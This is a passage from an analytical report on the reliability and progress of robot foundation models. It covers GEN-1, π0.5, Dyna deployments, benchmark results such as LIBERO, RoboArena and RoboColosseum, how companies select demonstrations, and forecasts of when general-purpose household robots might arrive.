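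A rough calculation suggests that the additional data played a small part. Generalist's dataset had grown about 1.9-fold since GEN-0, which would cut failures from 36% to about 30% with an exponent of 0.3, or to about 25% with an exponent of 0.6. These exponents come from other robots, so the true effect could be different, but it would have to be much larger for data alone to explain a 1% failure rate. Better pretraining methods probably helped too, because in some tests GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task data and fine-tuning steps.

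An hour of robot data per task is very little. LeRobot's *Unfolding Robotics*, an account of an open project, describes a two-armed robot that folds random T-shirts with 90% success after about 131 hours of demonstrations. That project used a different robot and different shirts, so the ratio of hours does not measure GEN-1's advantage. It is also unclear whether Generalist's hour includes the robot's own practice. An hour is enough to fold about 100 boxes at GEN-0's speed, while Physical Intelligence's robots made 1,920 attempts at their box task.

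The runs of 200 boxes and 100 phones without a failure are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. A robot that fails 1% of the time would fold 200 boxes in a row without a failure in about 13% of runs, and pack 100 phones in a row in about 37%. A company could easily get both by filming for several days and publishing the best stretch. The run of 1,800 blocks is stronger evidence, because a robot with a 1% failure rate would almost never achieve it.

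A run "without intervention" can also include failures. SiliconANGLE's *dyna robotics debuts dyna 1 foundation model powering robots* (2025) describes an internal test in which a pair of arms folded more than 700 napkins in 24 hours with no human help. The success rate was 99.4%, so about four folds failed and the robot carried on. If Generalist counted its runs in the same way, the table's last column gives an upper bound only on failures that required a person.

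### Folding a box in 12 seconds

GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds. GEN-0 and π0 took about 34 seconds on identical boxes, and π*0.6 took about as long on a similar one. These times run from first touch to finished box and exclude fetching the cardboard and putting the box away. GEN-1 also packs a phone into its case in 15.5 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0.

Robots are hard to speed up because at higher speeds friction changes, camera images blur, and the policy has less time to react if a flap springs back. Generalist credits the gain partly to practice, which let the robot become faster than its demonstrations, and partly to a new version of Harmonic Reasoning, its method for running the model. It also credits the faster movements in its pretraining recordings. It does not say how much each contributed either.

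Higher speed makes reliability more important. At 34 seconds a box, a box-folding robot that fails 1% of the time has about one failure an hour. At 12.1 seconds, it handles nearly 300 boxes an hour and fails on about three, so if each failure requires a person, it needs help about three times as often.

### The Robot Olympics

Generalist chose its own tasks and acknowledges that some others it tried did not reach 99%. The Robot Olympics is a useful comparison because an outsider, Benjie Holson, chose the tasks. He proposed everyday jobs in five categories, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports how a model based on π0.6 performed after fine-tuning on under nine hours of data for most tasks.

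The robot earned gold in three categories, for going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. It earned silver in the other two, for turning a sock inside out and using a dog-waste bag. It missed gold in one of these because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and in the other because it could peel an orange only with a tool, which was against the rules.

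Success averaged 52% and task progress averaged 72%. The company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model on the same tasks, without π0.6's robot pretraining. That model never succeeded and averaged 9% progress. Because it had already learned from images and text, its failure is good evidence that the robot pretraining mattered.

Holson told Scientific American that he had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to need force sensors, and had "wildly underestimated" what a robot could do with cameras and simple grippers. But according to Rivière and Denain, the robot took about five times as long as a person to use a key and about twenty times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt.

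Physical Intelligence did not use Recap here or otherwise try to maximize the success rate. Practice would probably have helped, but halving the failures once would only have raised success from 52% to 76%, and reaching 99% would have taken between five and six halvings.

### Human help at working sites

Among the laundry-folding robots that Rivière and Denain reviewed, those of Dyna Robotics had the strongest evidence of sustained work. They folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, or about 2,200 a day, and 99% passed the quality check. heise online reports that the company's robots run for up to 16 hours a day in hotels, laundries and other businesses. These towels are uniform, which makes them much easier to fold than a family's laundry.

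Dyna's napkin folding has also moved from the laboratory into restaurants. Faisal (2026), in *Napkin-Folding Robot Startup Dyna Robotics Eyes $3 Billion Valuation*, writes that Dyna's robots were folding nearly 1,600 napkins a day for the restaurant chain Din Tai Fung before a wider rollout began in August 2026. This is more than twice the output of the 24-hour test, although the count may cover more than one robot. A daily total doesn't show how often staff had to step in.

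Two companies that use π0.6 have measured human help more directly, in accounts published by Physical Intelligence (2026) in February. Weave's robot folds customers' clothes at a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. Remote staff take over when a robot has trouble. *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (RoboHorizon, 2026) reports that Weave's robot ran autonomously 92% of the time and gives Ultra's speed as 165 items an hour. Ultra reports 96.4% autonomy over a full shift.

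Over eight hours, 92% autonomy leaves about 38 minutes of human work. If Ultra also measures autonomy by time, its robot needed about 17 minutes. In principle, one person could look after 12 robots that each need help 8% of the time. But if they need help at random times, two or more will need it at once about a quarter of the time, and some will have to wait. The labour saved therefore depends on how often robots need help and how long each intervention lasts, as well as on the autonomy percentage.

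Performance at both sites improved when pretraining included their own recordings. At Weave, this halved interventions per load of laundry and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%. Throughput rose at Ultra. The companies had used ordinary fine-tuning instead of Recap, so practice might reduce interventions further. Ultra also feeds its interventions back into training, so the next version of the model trains on examples of problems the last one could not handle.

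A warehouse can ship nearly every order correctly even if its robot often gets stuck, as long as people are ready to step in. In that case, the share of orders that reach customers with errors is a poor measure of the robot's reliability.

### From one job to any command

Dyna's own figures show that a success rate from one site may not hold at another. In August 2026, Dyna Robotics compared DYNA-2 with DYNA-1. Both completed the task 99.9% of the time, but DYNA-2's work met the customer's quality standard 1.55 times as often, so DYNA-1's pass rate was at most 65% (100% divided by 1.55). At a new customer's site, with no training there, the pass rates were 87% for DYNA-2 and 46% for DYNA-1. Both are below the 99% pass rate in the towel deployment, though the items and standards probably differed too.

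Practice works well on a repeated job because the same problems recur. In 600 attempts at folding one shirt, a problem that arises once in 100 attempts will appear about six times. If the robot spreads those 600 attempts over 300 household commands, it tries each command twice and will probably not encounter most of the rare problems. Somebody also has to define success for each command, which is simple for a shirt folded with its collar facing up but harder for "tidy the living room".

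A robot's surroundings also affect how well it performs a task. Rivière and Denain report that the battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that insert connectors into battery packs. They found no robot that had attempted to connect the cables inside a PC case, where space is tight and the robot can't see well. The physical action is similar, but success at the first job is little evidence that a robot would succeed at the second.

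*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites an estimate from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. This is compatible with a 99% success rate on towels because the tasks are different.

Longer jobs are also harder to keep running. Dyna's Taku, a wheeled robot with two arms released in September 2026, handles a whole laundry room, including the washers, dryers and shelves. World Journal's *北加華人新創推出「洗衣服」AI機器人 會洗衣、烘乾、折毛巾* reports that one cycle has 79 steps and 13 decisions, such as whether to stop folding when a dryer finishes. If the steps failed independently and the robot could not correct its mistakes, a robot with a 99% chance of success at each step would complete only 45% of cycles. To complete 90%, it would need a 99.87% chance at each step. Taku can pick up dropped towels and press a button again, so it doesn't need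 to be that accurate on the first attempt. Even so, Dyna claims up to an hour of unaided work in the laundry room, compared with 24 hours for napkins.

Some reliability carries over. π0.7 matched the specialists that had practised single tasks, partly by training on their attempts. DYNA-2 reached 87% at a new site, up from its predecessor's 46%, and Dyna credits pretraining on human video. At 87%, the customer would still reject about one item in eight.

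## How fast progress has been: comparable results and independent tests

Dyna's test at a new customer's site is unusual because it compared two models on the same job, using the same quality check. Most published success rates come from tests that nobody repeated with an earlier or later model, so only a handful of comparisons can show how fast robots have improved. In most of those, the company that built the newer model also ran the test.

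### Successive models on the same tests

A like-for-like comparison uses the same tasks, robot, scoring rule and amount of task-specific data. The table lists pairs of results that meet all four conditions or come close, and a dagger marks those that miss any of them. The scores are success rates, except for Dyna's, which are the share of items that met the customer's standard.

| Models | Test | Months apart | Earlier score | Later score | Fall in failures | Tester | Equal task-specific data? |
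|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, RT-2 | Familiar commands | 7 | 92% | 91–93% | About none | Google, the developer | Yes |
| RT-1, RT-2 | New objects, backgrounds and places | 7 | 32% | 62% | 44% | Google, the developer | Yes |
| π0, π0.5 | 30 tasks, a separate policy for each | 6 | 28.3% | 42.7% | 20% | RoboChallenge | Yes |
| π0, π0.5 | The same 30 tasks, one policy for many | 6 | 9.0% | 17.7% | 10% | RoboChallenge | Probably |
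| LingBot-VLA, LingBot-VLA 2.0 | Nine tasks on an AgileX robot | 6 | 30.0% | 34.4% | 6% | Robbyant, the developer | Probably |
| DYNA-1, DYNA-2† | One job at a new customer's site | About 16 | 46% | 87% | 76% | Dyna, the developer | None from the site, otherwise unknown |
| GEN-0, GEN-1† | Vacuums, boxes and phones | 5 | 64% | 99% | 97% | Generalist, the developer | Unknown |

Generalist calls its comparison "apples-to-apples" but reports the amount of robot data only for GEN-1, about one hour per task. GEN-1 also learned from practice, so it may have had more experience with each task than GEN-0. Dyna didn't train either model at the new site, but DYNA-2's training may have included more of the same kind of work elsewhere.

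The comparison of π0 and π0.5 deserves the most weight, because outsiders ran it. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes an online service that lets anyone control its ten robots. The service supplies up to 1,000 demonstrations for each of 30 tabletop tasks, and everyone fine-tunes on those. With a separate policy for each task, the scores correspond to 85 successes in 300 attempts for π0 and 128 for π0.5, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

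π0.7 is missing from the table. Physical Intelligence found it much better than π0.5 at following instructions in unfamiliar homes, but the largest outside test, described below, used π0.5.

Converting each row to an annual rate gives unreliable figures. If failures kept falling at the same pace, they would fall by 63% a year on RT-2's new conditions, 36% on π0.5's separate policies and 12% on LingBot-VLA's nine tasks. The same calculation gives an implausible 99.98% a year for GEN-1. At that pace, a robot that failed at one box in three would fail at about one in 15,000 a year later.

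The measured rate of progress also depends as much on the test as on the models. RT-2 showed no measurable improvement on familiar commands but a large one in new conditions. Between π0 and π0.5, failures fell by 36% a year when each task had its own policy and by 18% a year when one policy handled many tasks. Companies also tend to release a model when they have an improvement to announce, so measuring from one release to the next probably overstates the pace.

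### Percentage points, failures and odds

The choice of scale can change which robot seems to have improved more. Raising the success rate from 50% to 75% halves failures, as does raising it from 98% to 99%, but the first gain is 25 percentage points and the second is only one. The last column again assumes that steps fail independently and that the robot can't repair its mistakes.

| Success rate per attempt | Gain in points | Average attempts per failure | Fewer failures in 1,000 attempts | Success on a 20-step task |
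|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 75% | 25 | 2 to 4 | 250 | About 0% to 0.3% |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 50 to 100 | 10 | 67% to 82% |

For a warehouse that pays somebody to fix each failure, the first improvement saves 25 times as much work per thousand attempts as the second. But the robot would still need help every few minutes. The second improvement doubles the time a robot can run unattended and makes long chores much more likely to succeed.

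On RoboChallenge, π0.5's success rate with separate policies was 14 points higher than π0's, an increase of half, and failures fell by 20%. With one policy for many tasks, the gain was 9 points and failures fell by only 10%, but the success rate nearly doubled. Physical Intelligence could truthfully have advertised either result as the larger improvement, depending on the measure it chose.

Odds, the number of successes per failure, are a common compromise. Going from 50% to 75% triples the odds (from 1 to 3), while going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles them (from 49 to 99). On this scale, π0.5's gain with one policy is slightly larger than its gain with separate policies. The rankings described below also use odds. Forecasts about a particular job, though, are safer when they are based on the success rate the job needs and the tests most like it.

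### Epoch AI's grades for 14 tasks

In their February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain defined 14 tasks and graded each by how close the best robot was to doing it commercially.

| Grade | Meaning | Number | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | 2 | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | 5 | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish |
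| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the required skills with reasonable reliability | 3 | Sorting packages on a conveyor, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the job in a limited area or role | 2 | Transporting a person in a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the job commercially and have proven their value | 2 | Picking and placing varied items, navigating underwater |

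Three of the four deployed tasks are navigation. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off course without harm, but one reaching for a glass cannot. Warehouse picking was the only one of the 11 object-handling tasks that robots did commercially.

The review found that developers rarely demonstrate transfer. Among the household tasks, only laundry and tidying had reasonable evidence of it. Physical Intelligence's robot, for example, turned a key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those particular locks. The closest thing to furniture assembly was a robot that held planks in place while a person drove the screws. Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume transfer unless a test shows it.

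Later evidence would clearly raise one grade, the one for laundry, which stayed at the laboratory stage because no robot was folding the full range of basic clothing commercially. In the same month, Physical Intelligence described a deployment that fits the definition of a pilot, in which Weave's robot folds customers' own clothes at a laundromat and runs without help 92% of the time.

Helix 2.5 made 67% of the beds in its test, all in unfamiliar homes, which strengthens the evidence for tidying a bedroom. These were trials, however, so the grade would stay the same. π0.7 toasted a bagel, which adds one more partial result for cooking. The grade for packages depends on how narrowly the job is defined. Ambi Robotics' machines had already sorted more than 100 million packages, but Epoch AI's version of the job also requires the robot to turn packages and spread out soft ones so that a scanner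 can read them.

The grades are coarse, so progress may have been faster than one changed grade in nine months suggests. Pretraining raised Helix 2.5's chore completion rate from 8% to 56%, and even an improvement of that size may not change a task's grade.

### LIBERO and its altered versions

Simulated tests are easy to repeat, so they could provide the long series of comparable results that is missing for real robots. The most popular is LIBERO, in which a simulated arm carries out 40 tasks such as moving a bowl. Researchers usually fine-tune a policy on LIBERO's demonstrations and then test it in very similar scenes.

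LIBERO scores no longer distinguish the best models. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers that has not been peer reviewed, finds several models scoring above 98%, all within about two points of one another. In a test of 500 trials, a score of 98% is compatible with true success rates from 96.4% to 98.9%, so the ranking of the top models may be due to chance. Only 16.7% of the papers report confidence intervals or anything similar. Strong recent models score only 40–55% on RoboCasa, a harder simulated test, so near-perfect LIBERO scores are a poor measure of how much remains to be done.

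A policy could also reach 98% partly by memorizing the scenes. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) checks for this by changing one thing at a time in LIBERO's tasks. It contains 10,030 altered versions, according to *DIVA* (2026), a paper on visual attention in robot policies. The official rules allow a policy to train only on the original demonstrations.

Scores fall by very different amounts. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an overall score of 84.6% for π0.5, compared with about 97% on the original tasks, so its failure rate rose about fivefold. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, scored 71.4%. The paper's own model did reasonably well overall, but when the camera moved, its success rate dropped by 78.8 points to 9.8%.

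*ΔWAM* (2026) reports a higher total of 87.8% for its own model and gives these results for six of the seven kinds of change. The number of versions comes from *DIVA*.

| What changed | Versions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's starting pose | 1,550 | 96.2% |
| Background | 1,076 | 94.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 1,537 | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 86.8% |
| Camera position | 1,599 | 60.9% |
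| Object layout | 1,525 | 58.4% |

The remaining 1,601 versions add noise to the images. Even with a perfect score on those, the average would be only 83.4%, so either the total of 87.8% is wrong, the team used a different mix of versions, or one of the other figures is wrong. The pattern across the rows is still useful, because the model worked with a new background but often failed when somebody moved the camera or the objects, which is common in a home.

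The 91.2% for new wording is weak evidence that the model understands instructions, because *LIBERO-Plus* rewrites the instruction without changing the task. If a policy ignored the words and did whatever it had learned to do in that scene, its score would not drop. Some failures suggest that this happens. In one example, the new wording asks for a "dark-colored dish", but the model goes for the cookies.

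A better test changes what the robot has to do, as the π0.7 team did when it swapped the dishes and the rubbish. LIBERO-PRO, another altered version of LIBERO, changes the task as well as object positions. *HexaShell* (2026), a paper on software for robots that general-purpose models control by writing code, reports that the best vision-language-action model on LIBERO-PRO's leaderboard scores 53% across five kinds of change. That is a failure rate of 47%, compared with about 2% for a model that scores near 98% on the original, although the leaderboard's entries may not be the same models.

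Code-writing systems do much better. *HexaShell* lists results of 94% to 98.8% on parts of LIBERO-PRO for systems built on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. These systems probably do better because they look for each object afresh and plan a path to it, so they have no habitual movement to repeat. The figures cover different subsets of the tasks, and one comes from only 200 trials, but they suggest that even the altered versions of LIBERO may soon be too easy to measure progress.

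### Blind comparisons on real robots

High scores in simulation don't guarantee similar results on hardware. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) set up *RoboArena*, a testing network at seven universities that compares policies on real Franka arms. A server picks two policies without naming them. A volunteer then arranges a scene, invents a task and types an instruction. The volunteer runs each policy from the same starting arrangement, scores its progress from 0 to 100 and says which did better.

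A standard way to turn such results into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each policy a rating θ and assumes that

*p*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

If policy A's rating is 1.1 higher than policy B's, A should win about 75% of the time. The software adjusts the ratings until they fit the recorded wins as closely as possible. Because a task that both policies fail provides little information about either, Atreya and colleagues also estimate how difficult tasks are and allow for policies that are unusually good at some of them.

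Researchers collected 612 paired comparisons of seven robot policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran all seven policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 trials. The ranking from paired comparisons matched the ranking from these trials more closely than a conventional test at one site did.

People try to influence rankings that matter. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an undated post by a robotics researcher, says that some teams volunteered to assess policies for RoboArena and then often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. A team could do this to drop comparisons that were going badly. The leaderboard now flags policies with few trials.

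Ratings of this kind are also relative. RoboArena's software keeps the average rating at zero, so if every policy improved equally, no rating would change. Measuring progress therefore requires keeping old policies in the pool and checking how far new ones outscore them. By that measure, progress has been modest, at least among the models on these lists. The post notes that π0.5, from April 2025, still held second place on RoboLab, a simulated test run by NVIDIA. It attributes this to the large amount of high-quality robot data used to train the model. NVIDIA says RoboLab's ranking closely matches RoboArena's.

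### 5,699 comparisons in six weeks

The newest outside test, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is much larger. It compared eight systems at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories, between 17 September and 28 October 2026. It used up to 30 hired full-time operators instead of volunteers. Five of the systems were vision-language-action models, and the other three were general-purpose models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

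In the first part of the test, the team fine-tuned each of the five on the same 100 demonstrations per task, recorded at the test site, and ran 25 trials. Each success rate in the table is an average over five tasks.

| Robot | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | G0.5 | LingBot-VLA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a low-cost arm | 82.4% | 77.6% | 59.2% | 40.0% | 36.8% |
| Franka arm | 42.4% | 84.0% | 54.4% | 16.0% | 40.8% |
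| Two YAM arms | 20.0% | 93.6% | 49.6% | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Unitree G1 humanoid | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

π0.5 was 18 months old by the end of the test and still led on two of the four robots. It also scored 84% and 93.6% there, compared with 42.7% on RoboChallenge's tasks. The model had not doubled in ability. The tasks were different, and probably easier.

The table also contradicts a test by Robbyant, the developer of LingBot-VLA 2.0, which found its model slightly better than π0.5 on both robots it used. In RoboColosseum, π0.5 succeeded at least twice as often on all three arm setups. Different tasks could explain some of the difference, and one of LingBot-VLA's zero scores came from a task that operators stopped after a single trial for safety. Robbyant's test may also have favored LingBot-VLA, because a developer usually knows how to get the best from its own model and has less reason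 to spend weeks tuning a rival's.

In the second part, operators chose everyday tasks and compared two systems without knowing which was which. Nobody fine-tuned a system for a particular task. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six categories, such as stacking or opening things. The success rate was 30.7% on tasks that operators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10.

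In 901 direct comparisons with specialized models, the general-purpose models made more progress in 394, less in 265 and equal progress in 242. But the same kinds of model that scored above 90% on parts of LIBERO-PRO rarely finished a task here. The tasks that operators considered reasonable in real kitchens seem much harder than those in altered simulations.

RoboColosseum is not entirely independent either. Several of its authors, including the corresponding author, also built MolmoAct2, which had the best relative score among the specialized models in all six categories. Two of the robots' checkpoints came from training on MolmoAct2's datasets. The blind comparisons make outright favouritism difficult, and MolmoAct2 never led after fine-tuning, but choosing those datasets may have helped MolmoAct2.

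The project also shows how much testing a stable ranking needs. Rankings based on random samples of about 1,123 comparisons agreed with the full ranking on 90% of model pairs, and those based on about 4,755 agreed on 95%. When Nguyen and colleagues split the sites into two halves, the two rankings for the low-cost arm agreed on only 59% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Whether any fixed set has run long enough

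RoboColosseum covers six weeks and RoboArena changes its tasks constantly, so neither yet provides a trend in success rates. RoboDojo has 18 real tasks as well as simulated ones. *RoboDojo* (2026) describes 180 trials for each of ten policies, along with tests of human operators who each had more than 1,500 hours of experience on such robots. The human results show how much of the failure comes from the robot's hardware. But RoboDojo's first leaderboard dates only from July 2026.

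Table30, RoboChallenge's set of 30 tasks, provides the best series of comparable results so far. In October 2025, π0.5 had the highest score for a single policy that had to do many tasks, at 17.7%. By June 2026, a model called DM0 had reached 37%, and the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) claimed 45%. Going from 17.7% to 45% is a 33% fall in failures over eight months.

The newer score, from a single policy for many tasks, is close to the 42.7% that π0.5 had achieved eight months earlier with a separate policy for each task. This matters for general-purpose robots because keeping a separate policy for every household chore would be impractical.

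Still, three scores over eight months are too few to establish a trend. College volunteers trained the π0.5 entry, while a research team prepared the Qwen model for the same known tasks, so some of the gain may come from better preparation. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check which model a user is running, because it stays on the user's computers. A few more years of entries, with π0.5 retested each year to detect any drift in the robots or cameras, would be far more informative.

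### How companies choose what to show

The main difference between company demonstrations and these tests is that the company decides what the public sees. It can choose the tasks, the objects, the best of several takes and when to publish, all of which make the results look better even if every published trial is genuine.

Suppose a robot succeeds 80% of the time on each of ten tasks, and the company that makes it tests each task 20 times. By chance, some tasks will come out near 90% and others near 70%. If the company publishes only the best three, they will average about 89%, so the failure rate will seem to have almost halved even though the robot hasn't improved. If those three tasks were tested again, they would average about 80%.

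The choice of tasks probably matters even more. Generalist does not say how many of its tasks fell short of 99%, or by how much. In the Robot Olympics, where an outsider set the tasks, Physical Intelligence averaged 52%, even though it knew the tasks in advance and could collect demonstrations of each.

Testers can also bias a result without noticing. Yakefu and colleagues gave the same tasks and models to several kinds of tester. People who had built the models got higher success rates because they gradually learned where to put a box so that the robot would succeed, and kept putting it there. People who had never seen the task got erratic results. RoboChallenge now asks testers to match the scene to a reference picture, as Toyota's testers did.

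Most of these problems have known remedies. A company can publish its tasks, scoring rules and number of trials before testing, report every task it attempted, and have the scene set up by people who don't know which policy is running. Figure did much of this with Helix 2.5, although it still chose the chores itself.

RoboColosseum could test only systems that its operators were able to run, which excluded GEN-1, DYNA-2, Helix 2.5 and π0.7. Its results can't confirm or refute the largest gains companies have reported. A company could resolve much of the doubt by submitting its new model and the previous one to the same outside test, with the same demonstrations for both.

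## Forecasting general-purpose robots from these trends

A general-purpose robot would do most of the manual jobs its owner asked for, in places it had never been, reliably enough that nobody had to watch. No published test comes close to measuring that, so every forecast extrapolates from a few dozen tasks to thousands of others. Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026 range from robots that run a household by 2030 to robot hands that are still "pathetic" compared with human ones in 2036.

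### The extrapolation argument

The usual case for optimism extends the curves from the scaling studies. It has four premises:

1. Data and computing for robots will keep growing.
2. As they grow, prediction error will keep falling.
3. As error falls, robots will complete more tasks.
4. Robots that succeed at the tested tasks will also succeed at untested ones.

If all four hold, general-purpose robots will arrive when the curve reaches the reliability that owners need.

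The first premise is safe for recordings of people. The largest collections of first-person video grew more than 300-fold in four years, and robot models use about 1% as much computing as the largest AI models, so they have room to grow. Money need not stop the growth soon either. Rintamaki, in *The One Nine Thesis*, puts high-quality real-world data at $40 to $60 an hour, so a million hours would cost $40–60 million. But he thinks a company that relied on such data alone would be unsustainable. Filling Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap at those prices would cost $35–53 billion.

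Hours of recordings are a poor measure of what a policy can learn. Recordings from robots themselves grew by only about half in two years, and repeated recordings become less useful. Asimov, a San Francisco start-up, sends cleaners wearing sensors into people's homes. The Hindustan Times reported in December 2026 that the first three-hour visit is free and later ones start at $10 an hour. This pricing suggests that Asimov learns much less from a kitchen it has already recorded.

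The second premise also has support, since Xiaomi, Generalist and Figure all found that error fell as pretraining data increased. But Figure's accurate forecast of its largest run extended only one doubling ahead. A forecast of general-purpose robots may need to extend ten or twenty doublings, and nobody knows where the error will stop falling.

The best support for the third premise is Xiaomi's experiment, in which eight times the data raised success from 53% to 75%. The objection is that more data can't fix some failures, such as those caused by a gripper too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve.

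The fourth premise is the weakest. Its strongest support is π0.7's work with an air fryer, and Ai and colleagues call such results the "first signs" that the model recombines skills. But the robot needed coaching, and none of the tests required a new kind of movement. When RoboColosseum's operators chose everyday tasks themselves, no system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category.

The other three premises are at least supported by trends with several points measured under the same conditions. None of the scaling studies tracked success on tasks that outsiders chose and the robots had not been trained on. A robot could therefore improve on every test now in use and still be useless for most of the tasks a household wants done.

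### Five years or seventy

Even with specific numbers, this argument settles little, because the answer depends heavily on the exponent α. Suppose robots start from RoboColosseum's 13% success rate and need to reach 90%. The failure rate then has to fall from 87% to 10%, a factor of 8.7. Under a power law with no floor, that takes 8.7^(1/α) times as much data.

An exponent of 0.3 fits Xiaomi's household tasks, and Sartor and Thompson's average for unfamiliar tasks is 0.155. Data might double every 5.6 months, based on Generalist's two totals, or every 3.4 years, based on the recent pace for robot recordings.

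| Exponent | Data needed | If data doubles every 5.6 months | If data doubles every 3.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 1,350 times as much | About 5 years | About 35 years |
| 0.155 | About 1.2 million times as much | About 9 years | Nearly 70 years |

All four combinations use published figures, and the longest wait is 14 times the shortest. RoboColosseum could not test π0.7 or Helix 2.5, so the best robots may be well above 13%, but starting the forecast from 50% would still leave a range of roughly 4 to 50 years.

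The calculation also assumes that methods stay the same, which makes it too pessimistic. Practice halved π*0.6's failures on several tasks without more pretraining data. But if more data can't fix some failures, the curve flattens before 90% and none of the dates apply.

### Task length as a yardstick

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a task a model can finish. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time skilled people take, that it completes half the time. The fitted curve has the form

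*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(*h*/*t*)))

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks, β averages about 0.6. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete 90% of tasks that take a person five minutes, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 18 seconds. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* likewise warns that horizons depend strongly on the reliability required and can differ between tasks by many orders of magnitude.

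Most of METR's work covers software, but its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other domains too, using nine existing benchmarks. In software, mathematics and science questions, time horizons were typically 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. The written results give a rate for one physical activity, driving, where the time horizon of Tesla's software took about 20 months to double.

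METR found exponential or faster growth in every field it examined, but outcomes could vary widely depending on the doubling time. Over five years, a doubling time of four months multiplies the horizon by about 33,000, while a doubling time of 20 months multiplies it by 8. Robot arms could follow either pace or neither. METR lists detailed results from RLBench, a simulated robot benchmark, among the data it still wants.

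A time horizon also makes sense only if longer tasks are harder. METR found little connection between video length and difficulty for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about clips shorter than two minutes and 67% about clips lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Length is a poor guide to difficulty in much robot work too. Pushing a small plug into a tight socket takes a person a couple of seconds, and robots often fail at it. Walking through a warehouse takes far longer, yet all nine general-purpose models in the Artificial Analysis benchmark managed it.

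For one repeated job, the time between failures is a better measure, and METR considers it valid for driving. If a packing robot needs help once an hour and its owner would accept helping it once in a 40-hour week, the time between failures must double a little over five times. That would take less than two years if it doubled every four months, and nearly nine years at Tesla's pace. A company with a year of intervention records could calculate its own rate, which would be more useful than either of these.

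### Self-driving cars as a precedent

Self-driving cars show how long the step from demonstration to service can take. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, describes their progress in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an essay from August 2026. He recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich. A race organized by the US defence research agency DARPA made the idea look practical in 2007, and he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's taxis in 2012. Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars.

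π0.5 did chores in unfamiliar homes in 2025. If home robots took 19 years from that point, as self-driving cars did from 2007, they would reach a similar stage in 2044. If π0.5 is instead comparable to the Munich car, they would get there in 2064. We can't use the history of self-driving cars to predict a date, but it shows that a good demonstration doesn't necessarily mean a product is close.

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, thinks robots will progress faster than self-driving cars did. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, an interview Patel published in September 2025, he says software for recognizing the surroundings was poor when Google began its car project in 2009 and is much better now. Language and vision models also supply some common sense, such as what a "slippery floor" sign implies. Most household mistakes do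 little harm, which is why parents let a child wash dishes without close supervision but not drive. A robot can therefore start with a narrow job, make mistakes and learn from correcting them.

The point about mistakes is much stronger for laundry than for handling a pan of boiling water. Levine accepts that some handling tasks are safety-critical, and he calls robotic manipulation "a much, much harder problem" in some ways than driving. His comparison with driving supports an early start for robots in jobs where mistakes are tolerable, but it gives no reason to expect the remaining jobs to follow quickly.

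Self-driving cars also show how remote help can hide a robot's dependence on people. Waymo's taxis have no driver, but staff at control centres respond to their requests for guidance, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the taxis encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent so many confirmation requests that replies were delayed and stationary taxis blocked junctions (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*). A company with ten thousand home robots would face the same risk if a software update or a popular new kind of packaging left them all needing help on the same morning.

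### Levine's dates

Levine estimates that a robot will be able to run a house in 2030, five years from September 2025. He gave this figure reluctantly, first saying only that a single-digit number of years was realistic, until Patel asked whether his median was above or below five. Levine prefers to forecast when robots will become useful enough to learn from their own work, after which each improvement should bring more work and more data. He hoped this would happen within one or two years.

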